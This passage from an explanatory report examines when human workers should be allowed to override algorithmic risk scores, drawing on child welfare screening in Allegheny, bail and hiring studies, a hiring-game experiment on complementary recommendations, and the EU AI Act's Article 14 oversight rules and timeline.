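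Free text is no safer, because a screener who learns that the word "drinking" raises the score can add it or leave it out. The British call center workers have an even stronger reason to adapt, since union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment scores can change variable pay by up to 40 percent. The researchers report stress and unexplained drops in scores, but did not measure whether workers now speak differently on calls. An agency that adds notes to a model should therefore keep checking the model's accuracy, because workers may write notes differently once the model uses them.

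### What a rule for overriding has to do

When workers' information stays out of the model, a good rule has to discourage bad overrides more than good ones. Suppose staff want to override the score and close 40 high-scoring reports. Of these overrides, 16 would improve on the score and 24 would make things worse by the same amount. A rule that stops half of each leaves 8 good overrides and 12 bad ones, so the agency would still do better by always following the score. A rule that stops 18 of the bad ones and 2 of the good ones leaves 14 good and 6 bad, so the agency gains from letting staff override.

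When workers have free discretion, nothing stops them from overriding the algorithm, so the results depend entirely on the workers. Lenders who could adjust a credit score did well, while most bail judges did worse than the algorithm. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with an algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. This gives reason to expect little from discretion in general, but the count does not separate people who had outside information from those who did not.

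Requiring a written reason should discourage workers from overriding when they have no particular fact in mind. It also gives designers a list of information they might add to the model. If supervisors keep writing that an absent father raised the score, the county has a good reason to start recording who lives with the child. But workers can write down a true fact that played no part in the decision, and some sound impressions are hard to put into words. Allegheny requires a written justification as part of a separate override process for supervisors, so researchers can't isolate the effect of the writing from its data. A county could measure that effect by requiring written reasons for overrides on a random half of reports.

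Requiring a supervisor's approval lets a second person correct a screener whose cutoff is unusually strict or lenient. It is less useful for checking the facts, because the supervisor usually knows about the call only from the screener. In Allegheny, the racial gap among families with equal scores narrowed most at the scores where overriding was hardest, but staff may have investigated some families only because a faulty score had flagged them. If closing a high-scoring report requires approval and investigating it does not, a busy screener will tend to investigate, even with a good reason not to.

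An agency could instead restrict only the workers whose overrides do badly. The bail study makes this plausible, because differences in skill between judges partly persisted from their earlier cases to their later ones. But neither that study nor the one on recruiters tested what happens when a manager takes discretion away from the worst performers, and doing so fairly would be difficult:

- Individual records are short. If half of a worker's 50 overrides turn out well, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 400 overrides with known outcomes.
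- Workers handle different cases. Allegheny's supervisors sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, whose overrides might look worse for that reason.
- Some mistakes never show up, because of selective labels. A judge who wanted a good record could get one by jailing more people.

An agency could avoid the last problem by comparing workers who are randomly assigned similar cases, as the bail researchers did, but few hotlines assign cases that way.

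### Recommendations for the cases workers find hard

McLaughlin and Spiess take a different approach, which is to change the recommendations instead of restricting the worker. They start from the fact that a recommendation matters only when someone follows it. If R is the recommendation and D is the decision the worker would make without one, the average loss has two parts:

average loss = loss from R where the worker follows it + loss from D where the worker ignores R or gets no recommendation

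A designer would do better to make R as accurate as possible for the cases where the worker is unsure and likely to follow it, rather than across all cases, because some of that effort would go into cases where the worker will ignore R.

In an online game that tested this, 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. The algorithm had only each applicant's personality type, from A to E. Perfect use of either the job or the personality type alone would lead to the right decision 76 percent of the time.

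The ordinary "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring type E because at least half of type E applicants were good. That was true only because of the engineers, whom participants could already recognize. Most type E applicants in sales and communications were bad, so the "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of the calculation and recommended rejecting type E. Two "triage" versions made no recommendation for types B and C.

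| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Triage | Reject | None | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | None | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

Participants using the predictive algorithm did no better than the algorithm alone, but they did clearly better with the complementary one because they often overrode its advice to reject an engineer. Giving no advice about some applicants helped when the remaining recommendations were predictive, but added no benefit when they were complementary. Designing the advice for the applicants whom participants could not judge by themselves produced the larger gain.

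This is good evidence for the principle, but the game made it easy to apply. Participants could look at a chart of how job and personality type related to quality, and they knew what the algorithm lacked. Even so, 376 of the 961 who got recommendations answered a question about their algorithm incorrectly, and the results for this group were too noisy to show much benefit. Another drawback of the approach is that a new employee who follows every recommendation will turn away good engineers.

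A hotline would find it harder to identify its equivalent of the engineers. Allegheny makes no recommendation for middling scores, but those are cases where the predicted risk is not extreme, which may not be the cases where screeners know best. To find where screeners know best, the county would have to record what they learned from calls and compare it with what later happened to the children. Answers to the adjustment question that Ibrahim and colleagues propose could supply part of that record, even if the county never added them to the model.

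### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of an AI system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must supply it so that the people overseeing it can "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, or not use it at all. These people must also be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. The provider's duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

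The article does not define a justified override or require anyone to record a reason. It also does not require that frontline workers hold the power to override, so an agency could apparently give that power to a supervisor. For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff need a second person's agreement to depart from a high score.

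Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the act that July to postpone it. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the technical standards companies need were not ready. The article will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas, which, according to the National Law Review, include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

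Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.
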